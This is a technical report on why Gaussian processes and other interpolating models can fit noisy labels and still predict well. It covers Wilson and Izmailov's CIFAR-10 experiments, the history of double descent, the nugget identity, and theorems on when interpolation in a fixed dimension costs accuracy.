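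Wilson says that when the data lie on a straight line, the fitted model will be that line, with all higher-order coefficients at zero. With a squared penalty this is only approximately true. In the two-point example, the penalty is 2 for the line and 1 for the curve, so the fit is the curve. More points along the line would bring the curve closer to it.

In Wilson's figure, a 150th-order polynomial with this type of penalty fits both simple and complex structured data reasonably well, and it passes through every point of a pure-noise dataset. A second experiment compared a 15th-order polynomial with the penalty to an ordinary 15th-order polynomial and a 2nd-order polynomial. It used three regression problems of varying complexity and a range of training set sizes. On average over 100 fits, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case.

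The polynomial is itself a Gaussian process. The penalty γʲwⱼ² is equivalent to a normal prior on wⱼ with mean zero and variance 1/(2γʲ), which gives the kernel

k(x, x′) = ½ Σ (xx′/γ)ʲ.

Minimizing Wilson's regression loss gives the posterior mean of that process. For inputs between −1 and 1, the kernel converges to a finite limit as the polynomial's order goes to infinity, so no order makes the model too large. The polynomial model makes the mechanism easier to see, but because it is a Gaussian process, it adds no independent evidence that different kinds of model behave alike.

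Wilson applies the same reasoning to a well-known result in Bishop's 2006 textbook, where the marginal likelihood is highest for a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson attributes this result, which seems to confirm that large models overfit, to a prior that treats all coefficients equally, like the γ = 1 penalty above. Rasmussen and Ghahramani had already shown in 2000 that with an order-dependent prior, the marginal likelihood favours high-order models built from sine and cosine waves.

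Soft preferences can also replace constraints in networks. Wilson cites experiments on molecules, whose relevant properties do not depend on their orientation. A network with a soft preference for rotational symmetry often predicted as well as one with the symmetry built in. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft version did significantly better.

### The 2020 experiment

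Wilson and Izmailov began with a one-dimensional demonstration, fitting a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel to points from a sine wave with a little normal noise. It followed the wave reasonably well. They then added many corrupted points drawn uniformly from a fixed range of values, and the Gaussian process fitted the combined data with no training error.

Their main test, like that of Zhang and colleagues, used CIFAR-10. They trained ten Gaussian processes with RBF kernels, each to distinguish one class from the rest. To save computation, each model used the 5,000 pictures in its class and a sample of 10,000 others. The combined classifier assigned a picture to the class whose model gave the highest confidence score.

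Class labels are not normally distributed around a mean, so the exact formula for the posterior does not apply. Wilson and Izmailov used variational inference, which searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. They kept all 15,000 training images in each model, although people often use this method to replace a large training set with a smaller set of summary points.

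The table shows their results along with two other experiments on the same images. The run from Zhang and colleagues is unregularized Gaussian-kernel regression, which corresponds to a Gaussian process with zero noise.

| Experiment | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Izmailov | random | 100% | 10.4% |
| Wilson and Izmailov | true | 72.8% | 54.3% |
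| Zhang and colleagues, kernel regression | true | 100% | 54% |
| Wilson, 2025 | growing share altered | 100% throughout | reasonable, then steadily lower |

Wilson and Izmailov wrote that Gaussian processes can exactly reproduce the behaviour Zhang and colleagues found, but their own results don't fully match it. The Gaussian process fitted every random label, and with true labels it predicted far better than the 10% expected from guessing. But it missed more than a quarter of the true training labels, whereas Zhang's unregularized networks fitted all of them. A defender of the textbook warning could reply that the Gaussian process predicted well only when it did not interpolate. The run therefore shows that a model that can fit noise can also generalize, but not that an interpolating Gaussian process can.

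The model fitted random labels better than true ones, which is odd, and Wilson and Izmailov do not explain why. One possible cause is the way they combined the ten models. The cat model trained on every cat picture, but each cat picture had only about a 22% chance of being in the dog model's training set. With true labels, a dog model that has learned what dogs look like may be very confident that an unfamiliar cat is a dog, and override the cat model. With random labels, nothing a model learns carries over to unfamiliar pictures, so the prediction usually comes from the model that trained on the picture as a member of its own class. Another possibility is that the kernel's length scale differed between the runs. Wilson and Izmailov give only its starting value, and fitting software often adjusts it to the data.

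Zhang's kernel regression supplies the missing evidence that a Gaussian process that interpolates CIFAR-10 can predict about as well as one that does not. It fitted every true label, used the same type of kernel on raw pixels, and reached almost the same test accuracy. However, this evidence comes from the paper that Wilson and Izmailov were criticizing.

Wilson and Izmailov also found that the estimated marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process fell steadily as they corrupted more labels, though they tested only two classes. A Bayesian version of a 20-layer convolutional network showed the same trend on CIFAR-10. These results fit their claim that both models support random labels but give them low prior probability. The evidence is indirect, because the Gaussian process estimate is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. This bound can fall because the marginal likelihood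 falls or because the approximation gets worse. The network estimate relies on a different approximation, so their agreement is somewhat reassuring.

### The 2025 figure

Wilson returned to the experiment five years later with a figure that addresses the interpolation problem. A Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 with no training error, even with altered labels. As the share of altered labels increases, the Gaussian process's test accuracy declines, and the marginal likelihood falls for both it and a residual network (a deep convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers).

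This is much closer to what Zhang and colleagues did with partly corrupted labels. If Wilson is right that the accuracy stays reasonable, a Gaussian process can fit many wrong labels and still use the correct ones to predict new pictures. Wilson says the experiment follows the 2020 paper, but the procedure must have changed, since the 2020 classifier missed 27.2% of the true labels. The discussion of the figure gives neither the accuracies nor the settings. It also does not compare the Gaussian process with one that allows for label noise, so readers can't tell how much fitting the wrong labels reduced accuracy. Belkin, Ma and Mandal's MNIST results with 10% label noise are better evidence on that question.

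### A sympathetic reviewer

One of the four reviewers of Wilson and Izmailov's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, agreed with their view of Zhang's results but did not think the experiment "brings much to the table". The reviewer thought the point should have been clear from the start, with or without a probabilistic perspective, as Pirmin Lemberger and Thomas Dietterich had said in public review comments.

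The formula for the zero-noise posterior mean supports the reviewer, since it shows without any experiment that the mean can fit random labels. Researchers also already knew that kernel methods could classify images far better than chance. This makes the experiment less original, but it helps the wider argument. If the combination of good prediction and the capacity to fit random labels follows from facts that were familiar before 2016, researchers should not have been shocked to find it in networks too.

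### Large models before deep learning

Bayesian statisticians had reasons to use very large models well before deep learning became popular. In 1995 David MacKay, a physicist who worked on Bayesian neural networks, wrote that it had become common for Bayesians to fit models with "more parameters than the number of data points". In a passage that Wilson and Izmailov quote, MacKay advised modellers to include every possibility they could imagine, even inputs that might be irrelevant, and to use inference to determine which inputs mattered.

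Radford Neal took this idea to its limit in the mid-1990s by studying networks with infinitely many hidden units. Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = Σ vⱼh(x; uⱼ), j = 1, …, H,

where uⱼ contains the weights going into hidden unit j and vⱼ is the weight coming out of it. Draw all the weights at random and independently, with the same distribution for every uⱼ, and give each vⱼ mean zero and variance ω²/H. The output at any input is then a sum of H independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal as H grows, provided the terms have finite variance. The network's prior therefore becomes a Gaussian process with kernel

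k(x, x′) = ω² E[h(x; u)h(x′; u)].

The number of hidden units, H, does not appear in the kernel. With this scaling, a network of 20,000 hidden units has the same prior covariance as one of 10,000, so doubling the network's size does not make its typical functions more irregular. Neal concluded that there was no need to keep a network small to avoid overfitting. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, found the argument compelling and saw no reason to believe that networks for real-world problems should have only a few hidden units. According to Wilson and Izmailov, this result triggered the machine learning community's work on Gaussian processes.

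This history shows that overparametrization was not new in the 2010s, but it explains only part of what surprised people. Neal and MacKay used Bayesian inference, which averages over all the weight settings compatible with the data, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent, which ends with a single setting. A Bayesian in 1995 could have expected the average to predict well and still have been surprised that a single setting, found without any explicit regularizer, also predicted well.

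### Double descent from 1989 on

Double descent has a similar history. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal named the phenomenon in a 2019 paper and discussed why it seemed to be absent from earlier literature. They plotted test error against the number of features, N, for a fixed number of training examples, n. As N increased, the error fell, rose to a peak at N = n, where the model can just fit the training data, and then fell again. The second fall seems to contradict the rule that more flexible models overfit more.

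A single training example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose a linear model has one feature, with the value 0.1 at the training input, and the label is 1. The only weight that fits is 10, so a new input whose feature has the value 1 gets a prediction of 10. With a second feature, whose value at the training input is 1, many pairs of weights fit the label, and the pair with the smallest norm is about 0.10 and 0.99. A new input with the value 1 for both features then gets a prediction of about 1.1. When N equals n, only one set of weights fits, and those weights may be huge. With more features, many sets fit, and the minimum norm can only fall or stay the same, since setting every new weight to zero gives back the old solution.

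*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) corrected the historical record by tracing the first experimental demonstration of double descent to Vallet and colleagues, who trained minimum-norm linear classifiers on artificial data in 1989. Vallet's group varied the number of examples instead of the number of features, but the effect depends on the ratio n/N. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved, for particular settings with very large N, that the error of such classifiers falls as soon as the ratio moves away from 1. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves for real data that look much like those in the 2019 paper. Wilson instead traces the origin to a 1989 paper by Opper and colleagues, and lists further examples from 1991 and 1993.

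Older work had also found ways to remove the peak. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review that calls the phenomenon by its older name, "peaking", reports that regularization can prevent it and that support vector machines (classifiers that keep the training points as far as possible from the boundary between classes) may not show it at all. But Loog and colleagues wrote that the 2019 paper's findings go significantly beyond the earlier ones, because the paper also reports double descent in two-layer networks and in random forests, which combine many decision trees.

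Random forests are useful to Wilson because they are neither linear models nor neural networks. Wilson's own example is a linear model with many weakly informative features, each equal to the label plus random noise. Its error curve has roughly the same shape as a residual network's as width increases. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) gives an even simpler example, in which polynomials of increasing degree approximate a sine function. Degree 5 fits well, degree 20 passes through every training point but swings wildly between them, and degree 50 predicts better than degree 20.

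Wilson and Izmailov argued that a model with a reasonable prior should not show double descent if one averages over its posterior. They tested this on residual networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100 (a similar set of pictures with 100 classes). With 20% of the labels randomly reshuffled, networks trained in the usual way showed clear double descent. When Wilson and Izmailov averaged over many networks sampled around several independently trained solutions, accuracy improved steadily with width.

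The reviewers asked whether an ordinary ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, would do the same. Wilson and Izmailov replied with results for eight widths. They called the figures errors, but one reviewer took them to be accuracies. The figures rise from 60% for the narrowest network to 71.4% for the widest, with one drop of a tenth of a point, so an ordinary ensemble also removes nearly all of the double descent. Wilson and Izmailov regard ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference, but someone who rejects that interpretation can conclude only that averaging helps.

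### What Wilson concedes

Wilson lists several properties that are relatively distinctive of neural networks, and does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. One property is representation learning, in which a network learns its own measure of similarity between inputs, while a standard Gaussian process uses a kernel whose form someone chose in advance. Another is mode connectivity. If we train the same network twice from different starting points, we get two different sets of weights. Simple curves often connect the two sets while keeping the training loss close to zero, even though the networks along a curve make different predictions on new inputs. Researchers used to think that every path between the two sets passed through much higher training loss.

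Wilson also thinks that networks are unusually general. A language model trained to continue text can forecast a series of numbers about as well as some models built for that purpose, without any change to its weights. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel also adapts its predictions to new data, but nobody has made one that works across such different kinds of problems.

Wilson also concedes that networks are not regularized in the same way as his polynomial, which affects the central argument more directly. The polynomial prefers simple functions because its loss includes the penalty γʲ, but ordinary networks are trained without such a penalty. Wilson argues that a network's size helps to create the preference, because in larger networks the weight settings that give simple solutions take up a greater share of all the settings that fit the data. But he accepts that research into how and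 why scale has this effect is at an early stage. "Soft inductive bias" therefore describes both the polynomial and the network, but the evidence for it differs. We can derive the bias from a formula for the polynomial and the Gaussian process, while for networks the evidence is mostly experimental.

### Which claims the reply answers

The case that existing theory is enough is strongest against the claims that the phenomena are new and that they are specific to neural networks. Researchers had reported double descent by 1989, and Bayesians were using models with more parameters than data by 1995. Kernel regression can fit arbitrary labels, and after fitting every true training label on CIFAR-10, it classifies new images far better than chance.

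Wilson disputes the claim that existing theory cannot explain the behaviour. He argues that older bounds based on a prior over functions, namely PAC-Bayes and countable hypothesis bounds, already cover both Gaussian processes and deep networks. The experiments with Gaussian processes are not enough to establish this. We also need to explain how a wrong label affects nearby predictions, and check that the bounds are tight enough to explain the observed test errors.

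## How a Gaussian process can fit every noisy label and still predict well

A Gaussian process fits a wrong label exactly by bending its mean function to pass through that label. The harm depends mostly on how wide the bend is. If it covers only inputs extremely close to the mislabelled one, new inputs will almost never fall inside it. A small change to the kernel reduces the bend's width to zero. The model then fits every label, but at new inputs it makes exactly the same predictions as an ordinary Gaussian process with a positive noise variance.

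### Moving the noise into the kernel

Start with an ordinary Gaussian process that has kernel k and noise variance s² > 0. Its posterior mean is

m(x) = k(x, X)α, where α = (K + s²I)⁻¹y,

and this mean does not generally pass through the labels. Now define a second kernel,

kₛ(x, x′) = k(x, x′) + s²δ(x, x′),

where δ(x, x′) is 1 if the two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise, and set the noise variance to zero. A function drawn from the new prior is a function from the old prior plus a separate random value, with variance s², at every single input.

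Suppose that no training input appears twice. The kernel matrix of the new process is then K + s²I, so the coefficients α are the same as before. At a new input, δ is zero for every training input, so the row of kernel values is also the same, and the mean is again m(x). At the i-th training input, the row has an extra s² in position i, which adds s²αᵢ to the mean. Since (K + s²I)α = y, we have m(xᵢ) + s²αᵢ = yᵢ. The new mean therefore passes through every label, and we can write it as

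m(x) + Σ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ)) δ(x, xᵢ).

Kanagawa and colleagues prove this identity and conclude that Gaussian process regression with noise is a special case of noise-free interpolation.

In the earlier example of two nearly identical photographs labelled +1 and −1, the ordinary mean with s² = 1 was about 0.09 at one and −0.09 at the other. The new mean is exactly +1 and −1 there, and it agrees with the ordinary mean at every other photograph. The choice of s² determines how much of the disagreement between the labels goes into the spikes. With s² = 0.01, the smooth part m(x) reaches 0.91 and −0.91, and the spikes supply only the remaining 0.09. Any positive s² allows a perfect fit, but if s² is too small, the smooth part follows the wrong labels too, so someone still has to choose it well, just as with an ordinary noise variance.

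The identity also has a version without probability. Under the new kernel, the squared norm of an interpolating function is the smallest possible value of

‖f‖² + Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/s²,

where f is the smooth part and ‖f‖ is its norm under the original kernel. A spike of height h therefore costs h²/s². Finding the interpolating function with the smallest norm means minimizing this sum, which is kernel ridge regression with λ = s²/n. For the two conflicting photographs, the squared norm is about 1.8 with s² = 1, compared with 20 under the original kernel, because a spike is a much cheaper way to reach a wrong label than a steep smooth function.

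Both models give the labels a joint normal distribution with mean zero and covariance K + s²I. They therefore have the same marginal likelihood,

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + s²I) − (n/2) log 2π.

They also make the same probabilistic predictions for labels at new inputs. The posterior variance of the new process is larger by s², but the ordinary model adds the same s² when it predicts a label rather than the underlying function. A dataset with distinct inputs therefore can't provide evidence for one model over the other. The models differ only if an input appears twice, because the second label has a new error in the ordinary model but must equal the first in the new process. Moving s² from the likelihood to the prior changes the Bayesian interpretation, but not the predictions at new inputs.

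### The nugget in geostatistics

Geostatisticians have long used the added term, which they call a nugget. Mohammadi (2026), in *Kriging and Gaussian processes*, traces their method to the South African mining engineer Danie Krige and to Georges Matheron, who gave it a mathematical basis in the 1960s. Geostatisticians describe an ore body with a semivariogram, which plots half the average squared difference between two samples against the distance between them. The curve would start at zero if the ore varied smoothly, but it often seems to start well above zero, even for samples taken side by side. Clark (2010), in *Statistics or geostatistics?*, explains that the name comes from ores such as those of the Witwatersrand gold reefs, where one sample may contain a nugget and the next may not.

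The jump can come from real variation over very short distances, from measurement error, or from both. Clark separated the two at the Geevor tin mine in Cornwall, using 41 adjacent samples, each six inches wide. The mine assayed each sample five times. On a logarithmic scale, repeated assays of one sample had a variance of 0.0133, while the nugget was about 0.2. Assay error made up less than 7% of the nugget, and the rest was real variation in the ore. A map that passes through every measurement is reasonable for such a mine, because the measurements are mostly correct. The same mathematics applies to mislabelled photographs, where the nugget consists entirely of error.

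Many authors also use "nugget" for a constant added only to the training matrix K, which is an ordinary noise variance. *An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* (2016) shows that the mean then generally misses the labels. The kriging package DiceKriging has separate settings for fine-scale variation and observation noise. In this report, a nugget is always part of the kernel itself, so the mean passes through the data.

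### One hundred labels and a constant kernel

The smallest useful example has a kernel equal to 1 for every pair of inputs, plus a nugget s². The smooth part can then only be a constant. Every entry of K is 1, so the equations for the coefficients are

Σⱼ αⱼ + s²αᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

Adding the n equations gives (n + s²) Σ αⱼ = nȳ, where ȳ is the average label. At a new input, every kernel value is 1, so the prediction is the sum of the coefficients:

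m(x) = nȳ/(n + s²).

At the i-th training input, the nugget adds s²αᵢ to this sum, so the prediction there equals yᵢ. With n = 100 and s² = 1, the model fits all 100 labels exactly and predicts 100/101 of their average everywhere else.

Suppose the inputs are 100 different photographs of cats, labelled +1 for "cat" or −1 for "dog", and ten of the labels are wrong. The average label is 0.8, so the mean at any new photograph is about 0.79. The model therefore classifies every new cat correctly, although it still gives −1 for each of the ten mislabelled photographs. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies a single label, would misclassify about one new cat in ten. The Gaussian process averages all 100 labels, so correcting one wrong label would change its prediction at a new photograph by only 2/101, or about 0.02. This model can't tell cats from dogs, because it predicts the same value for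 every new photograph. A smooth kernel also averages the labels, but gives more weight to those of similar photographs.

The same averaging works in regression. If each label is a fixed true mean plus noise with variance 1, the average of 100 labels has a squared error, and therefore an excess risk, of about 0.01. With 10,000 labels, the excess risk is about 0.0001. The overfitting in this simple setting is benign even in the theorists' strong sense, because the excess risk tends to zero as the number of labels grows.

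In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) tested a classifier called "memorize-and-smooth" that works in a similar way. Each input had one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no features. Random label flips put the noise floor at 15%. The classifier returns the stored label for any input in the training set and otherwise takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative value. With 4,096 training examples, its excess risk was 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a random forest and 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule. All three had a training error of 0.001 rather than zero, presumably because a few inputs occurred more than once with different labels.

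Nikolaou proves that every interpolating classifier stores the same amount of information about the label noise. These classifiers can differ only in how much of that information affects their predictions at new inputs. In the experiment, a new input can coincide with a training input. There are 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible inputs, and the training set covers just under 0.8% of them. On those inputs, the classifier repeats a stored label, which raises its expected error there by 0.10. Multiplying 0.8% by 0.10 gives 0.0008, which is nearly all of the measured excess risk.

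### Spikes with a small width

The nugget makes the mean jump at every training input, so a sceptic could call the model an ordinary regression with a lookup table attached. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, showed that the jump is not essential. They replaced the nugget with a narrow continuous spike, which gives a kernel such as

k(x, x′) + s² exp(−|x − x′|/w),

where w is a very small width. The zero-noise mean is then

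Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + s² Σ αᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|/w).

If w is much smaller than the distances between training inputs, the spikes barely overlap. The narrow kernel's matrix is then close to the identity matrix, and the coefficients are close to those of the nugget process. The first sum nearly equals the ordinary regularized prediction. The second sum has a spike about yᵢ − m(xᵢ) high at each training input and is almost zero elsewhere.

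For example, suppose 100 training inputs are 0.01 apart on an interval of length 1, and the spike width w is 0.0001. If each spike has a height of 1 or −1, it adds about w to the average squared value of the spiky part, so all 100 add about 0.01. A nearest-neighbour rule that fit the same wrong labels, with errors of the same size, would spread each error over an interval of length 0.01, so its average squared error would be 1.

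Haas and colleagues illustrated the difference with 15 noisy points on a circle. Interpolating with the ordinary Laplacian kernel predicted poorly because the noise distorted predictions between the points. A kernel combining a wide Laplacian with a narrow one also fit all 15 points exactly, but its predictions were close to the best possible. They also proved that the excess risk of such kernels can tend to zero even with few input dimensions, if the narrow kernel's spikes become smaller and narrower at suitable rates.

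The ordinary Laplacian kernel works poorly here because a single length controls both the smooth part and the spikes. Bartlett and colleagues compare its interpolating function in one dimension to a rope hanging from nails, where each nail's position is an input and its height is the label. The rope's shape between two neighbouring nails depends only on those two labels. With a very large length, the function becomes straight lines between the labels, which average out only about a third of the noise variance. With a very small length, it becomes narrow spikes with zero in between, so it doesn't learn the signal.

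Adding a narrow Laplacian kernel to a wide one changes only the norms of the functions in the kernel's function space, not which functions are in it. This changes which interpolating function has the smallest norm. The wide kernel and the sum illustrate Wilson and Izmailov's distinction between which functions a model can represent and how much weight it gives each one.

Bartlett and colleagues review interpolating methods that predict well, and in each they find the same split between a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that fits the noise. One such method predicts with a weighted average of the labels within a distance h of the new input. In one dimension, the weights can be (|x − xᵢ|/h)^(−0.4), which become infinite at a training input, so the average must equal the label there. But the spike is narrow. With about 100 labels spread evenly within the distance h, a mislabelled example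 just h/1,000 from the new input gets only about 9% of the total weight. The training error is zero whether h is too large, too small or just right.

### Why high-dimensional kernels regularize themselves

When inputs have many coordinates, an ordinary kernel can produce much the same effect as a deliberately added nugget or spike.

Suppose each input has d independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and use the squared-exponential kernel with length ℓ = √d. The squared length of each input is then close to d. The inner product ⟨x, x′⟩ of two different inputs is typically only about √d, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Expanding the squared distance in the kernel gives

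k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|²/2d) ≈ e⁻¹ exp(⟨x, x′⟩/d).

For two different inputs, ⟨x, x′⟩/d is close to zero, so the last factor is nearly 1 + ⟨x, x′⟩/d. The kernel is therefore about 0.37 + 0.37⟨x, x′⟩/d. If we apply this formula to an input paired with itself, we get 0.74, but the true kernel value is 1. The missing 0.26 appears only on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, so

K ≈ 0.37 J + 0.37 XXᵀ/d + 0.26 I,

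where J is the matrix of ones and X now denotes the n × d matrix of training inputs. The last term acts as a nugget of 0.26. A new input is almost never very close to a training input, so its kernel values contain only the first two terms. The zero-noise Gaussian process therefore predicts approximately like a Bayesian linear regression with a noise variance of 0.26, even though it fits every label.

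A 2010 theorem by El Karoui, which Bartlett and colleagues adapt, shows that small errors in single entries do not add up across a large matrix when d and n are of similar size. For a kernel of the form h(⟨x, x′⟩/d), the nugget is approximately h(1) − h(0) − h′(0). It comes from the curvature of h, so a linear kernel has no nugget.

The kernel in this example falls gradually over a distance of about √d, with no visible spike. The other inputs are all about √(2d) away, so the region around each training input is empty. In low dimensions, that region would contain many other inputs, and a wrong label would affect the predictions for all of them.

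The drawback of this regularization is that the smooth part of the kernel is linear, so the model can't learn a curved function and treats the curved part of the true function as if it were noise. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the result can also be read as a negative one about the usefulness of kernels in this setting. With more data, the smooth part also includes quadratic functions, roughly once n is well above d², and cubic ones, roughly once n is well above d³.

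Very many weak features can also regularize a linear model. For example, a model might have one constant feature, equal to 1 for every photograph, and a million independent random features, each with mean zero and variance one millionth. Together, the weak features add about 1 to the kernel value of a photograph with itself, but typically only about 0.001, positive or negative, to the value for two different photographs. The resulting kernel is almost exactly the constant kernel with a nugget of 1.

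With the 100 cat photographs, the minimum-norm solution fits all ten wrong labels. At a new photograph, the weak features typically change the prediction of 0.79 by about 0.006. With 1,000 weak features of the same total variance, the typical change would be about 0.2. Adding parameters therefore makes fitting the noise less harmful, because it spreads the noise over more directions, and a new input has little in common with any of them. Bartlett and colleagues call this effect self-induced regularization and distinguish it from implicit regularization, which comes from how gradient descent selects one of the many functions that fit the data.

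This mechanism could explain two earlier results on handwritten digits. Liang and Rakhlin found that adding a ridge penalty rarely improved kernel regression on MNIST, which makes sense if the kernel matrix already contained enough regularization. Belkin, Ma and Mandal found that fitting wrong labels reduced accuracy less with the Laplacian kernel than with the Gaussian kernel. The Laplacian kernel drops more sharply near zero distance, so it should have a larger built-in nugget.

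A larger nugget would also help explain why the Laplacian kernel needed far fewer passes through the data to fit random labels. Mohammadi points out that a nugget raises every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix by the same amount, which reduces the ratio of the largest to the smallest. Iterative methods usually converge faster when this ratio is small. For the two similar photographs, a nugget of 1 reduces it from 19 to about 2.6. But the pixels of a digit are far from independent, so El Karoui's theorem does not apply directly, and this explanation is still a conjecture.

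### An ordinary regularized model with probability one

If the inputs have a continuous distribution, a new input matches one of the n training inputs with probability zero. The zero-noise process with a nugget therefore has exactly the same expected error as the ordinary Gaussian process with noise variance s², and any theorem about the expected error of the ordinary model also holds for the interpolating one. Statisticians already have many such theorems, including those Kanagawa and colleagues review on how fast the error falls as data accumulate, so we need no new theory to explain how this model can fit noise perfectly and still predict well.

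The example also shows why the generalization gap can be misleading. If new cat photographs also have wrong labels 10% of the time, the predictions of the smooth part of the model differ from 10% of the training labels and 10% of the new ones, so its gap is zero. The full model fits every training label, so its gap is ten percentage points, even though it makes the same predictions as the smooth part for every new photograph.

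Classical capacity bounds work on the smooth part of the model, which has a single adjustable number, but work poorly on the full model, which can fit any labels. A theorist can bound the expected error of the smooth part and then add the error from the spikes, which is zero for a nugget and small for narrow spikes. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that deep networks also split into a simple component, to which uniform convergence applies, and a complex one that fits the noise with little effect on accuracy.

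The nugget identity is strong evidence against the textbook warning, because it shows that zero training error on noisy labels doesn't have to harm prediction at all, but it is weaker evidence about any particular kernel or network. Bartlett and colleagues call it "rather obvious" that any predictor can be made to interpolate by adding small spikes at the training points. It is harder to establish whether a standard method keeps the noise in narrow spikes without being designed to. Wilson and Izmailov used an RBF kernel for the Gaussian processes they trained on CIFAR-10, so this explanation covers those models only to the extent that, on those images, the kernel matrix behaves like a smooth part plus a large enough multiple of the identity.

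## When fitting the noise is harmless and when it costs accuracy

Interpolation is harmless when the kernel includes a nugget, because the nugget explicitly models the noise. Standard kernels have no nugget, and whether interpolation with them reduces accuracy depends largely on the number of input dimensions. If that number stays fixed as data accumulate, fitting noisy labels usually leaves excess risk that more data doesn't remove, but the excess risk can go to zero if the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples.

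### Straight lines between noisy labels

The posterior mean can be found exactly when the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the kernel is k(x, x′) = min(x, x′). Functions drawn from this Gaussian process are Brownian motion, random paths that start at zero and change independently over separate intervals. The squared norm of a function f under this kernel is the integral of its squared slope, ∫ f′(x)² dx. A straight line between two neighbouring labels makes this integral smallest, so with zero noise variance the posterior mean joins the labels by straight lines.

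Let σ² be the true variance of the errors in the labels, as opposed to s², the noise variance that the model assumes. Suppose a new input lies a fraction t of the way from one training input to the next. The prediction is 1 − t times the left label plus t times the right one, so the errors in the two labels give it a variance of

σ²((1 − t)² + t²).

This is σ² next to a training input and σ²/2 halfway between two, and its average over t is 2σ²/3. With more data, the training inputs lie closer together, so the lines follow the true function more closely. But each prediction still uses only two labels, so the noise contributes 2σ²/3 however many examples there are. The expected error tends to 5σ²/3, compared with a noise floor of σ², so the overfitting is tempered.

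The nearest-neighbour rule has a limiting excess risk of σ², and averaging two labels reduces this by a third. In classification, averaging doesn't reduce the error at all. Suppose every input belongs to the class coded +1, but 10% of the training labels are −1. The line between a correct label and a wrong one crosses zero exactly halfway, so the sign of the mean always matches the nearest label. The error on clean test labels is therefore 10%, the same as for the nearest-neighbour rule.

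The same prior gives a much smaller error when the model allows for noise. Suppose there are 10,000 evenly spaced inputs, σ² = 1, and the model's noise variance is also set to 1. The mean then averages the labels with weights that fall by a factor of e for every 0.01 of distance, which makes it about as accurate as a plain average of 400 labels. The noise contributes about 0.0025 to the mean squared error instead of 0.67. Adding a nugget of 1 to the kernel would give the same figure while still fitting every label.

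Nikolaou distinguishes the three outcomes by how much of the stored noise appears in predictions at new inputs. As the dataset grows, this share approaches zero for a benign classifier and a fixed fraction for a tempered one, while even the average prediction of a catastrophic classifier is wrong over part of the input space.

### The cost in a fixed number of dimensions

Unlike the Brownian kernel, the Laplacian kernel, exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), has an adjustable length scale ℓ. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved that no choice of ℓ makes interpolation benign if the dimension d is fixed and odd. They assumed that the inputs fill a ball fairly evenly, the true function is smooth and not zero everywhere, and each label has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability. With probability close to 1 for large n, the excess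 risk stays above a positive constant for every ℓ at once, so choosing ℓ from the data, for instance by maximizing the marginal likelihood, does not remove the excess risk.

The proof compares ℓ with the typical distance between neighbouring inputs, which is about n^(−1/d). If ℓ is not much shorter than this distance, the mean cannot bend sharply, and each label error distorts the predictions over a region with a volume of about 1/n. Together, the n regions fill a fixed share of the space. If ℓ is much shorter, the distortions are narrow, but the mean also falls towards zero between the training inputs and misses the true function. The theorem excludes a true function that is zero everywhere because falling to zero would then be correct.

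*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) extends the conclusion to translation-invariant kernels, which depend only on the difference x − x′, again for any length scale. These include the RBF kernel. In *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression*, Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) found that interpolation with the RBF kernel in a fixed dimension never reaches the noise floor, even with a tuned length scale, and that with enough noise it predicts worse than a model that ignores the inputs.

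All of these results concern the interpolating function with the smallest norm. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, removed that restriction. A Sobolev space contains functions whose derivatives up to some order k are not too large on average, where "on average" means after raising them to a power p and integrating. For p = 2, the function spaces of many common kernels are of this kind. Karhadkar and colleagues consider every interpolating function whose norm is at most γ times the smallest possible one. With high probability, once n is large enough, the excess risk of all of them is at least

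C γ^(−pd/(kp − d)),

where C is positive and does not depend on n.

Their proof starts with an interpolating function made of separate bumps, one at each training input, which limits how large the smallest norm of an interpolating function can be. They then show that many inputs with noisy labels are not too close to any other input. Finally, they show that an interpolating function with a norm near the minimum cannot return quickly to the true value around such an input, so it is wrong over a neighbourhood of that input.

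The guarantee weakens quickly as γ grows. For the Laplacian kernel in three dimensions, k = 2 and p = 2, so the exponent is −6, and allowing twice the norm lowers the guaranteed excess risk by a factor of 64. The theorem therefore does not contradict the narrow-spike kernels of Haas and colleagues, which predict well after fitting noise in few dimensions, because the norm under the original kernel rises further and further above the minimum as their spikes become narrower than the gaps between inputs.

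The theorem also requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p. This excludes the RBF kernel, whose functions have derivatives of every order, and the straight-line example, where k = 1, p = 2 and d = 1. That example still has a permanent excess risk, so the upper limit on k probably reflects the method of proof.

Interpolating methods do not all fail in a fixed dimension. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies weighted averages whose weights become infinite at the training inputs. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, overfitting by these averages can be benign, tempered or catastrophic, depending on a parameter that controls how local the average is. The negative results are about methods that choose the smoothest function through the labels, or one nearly as smooth, including a Gaussian process with a standard kernel and zero noise variance.

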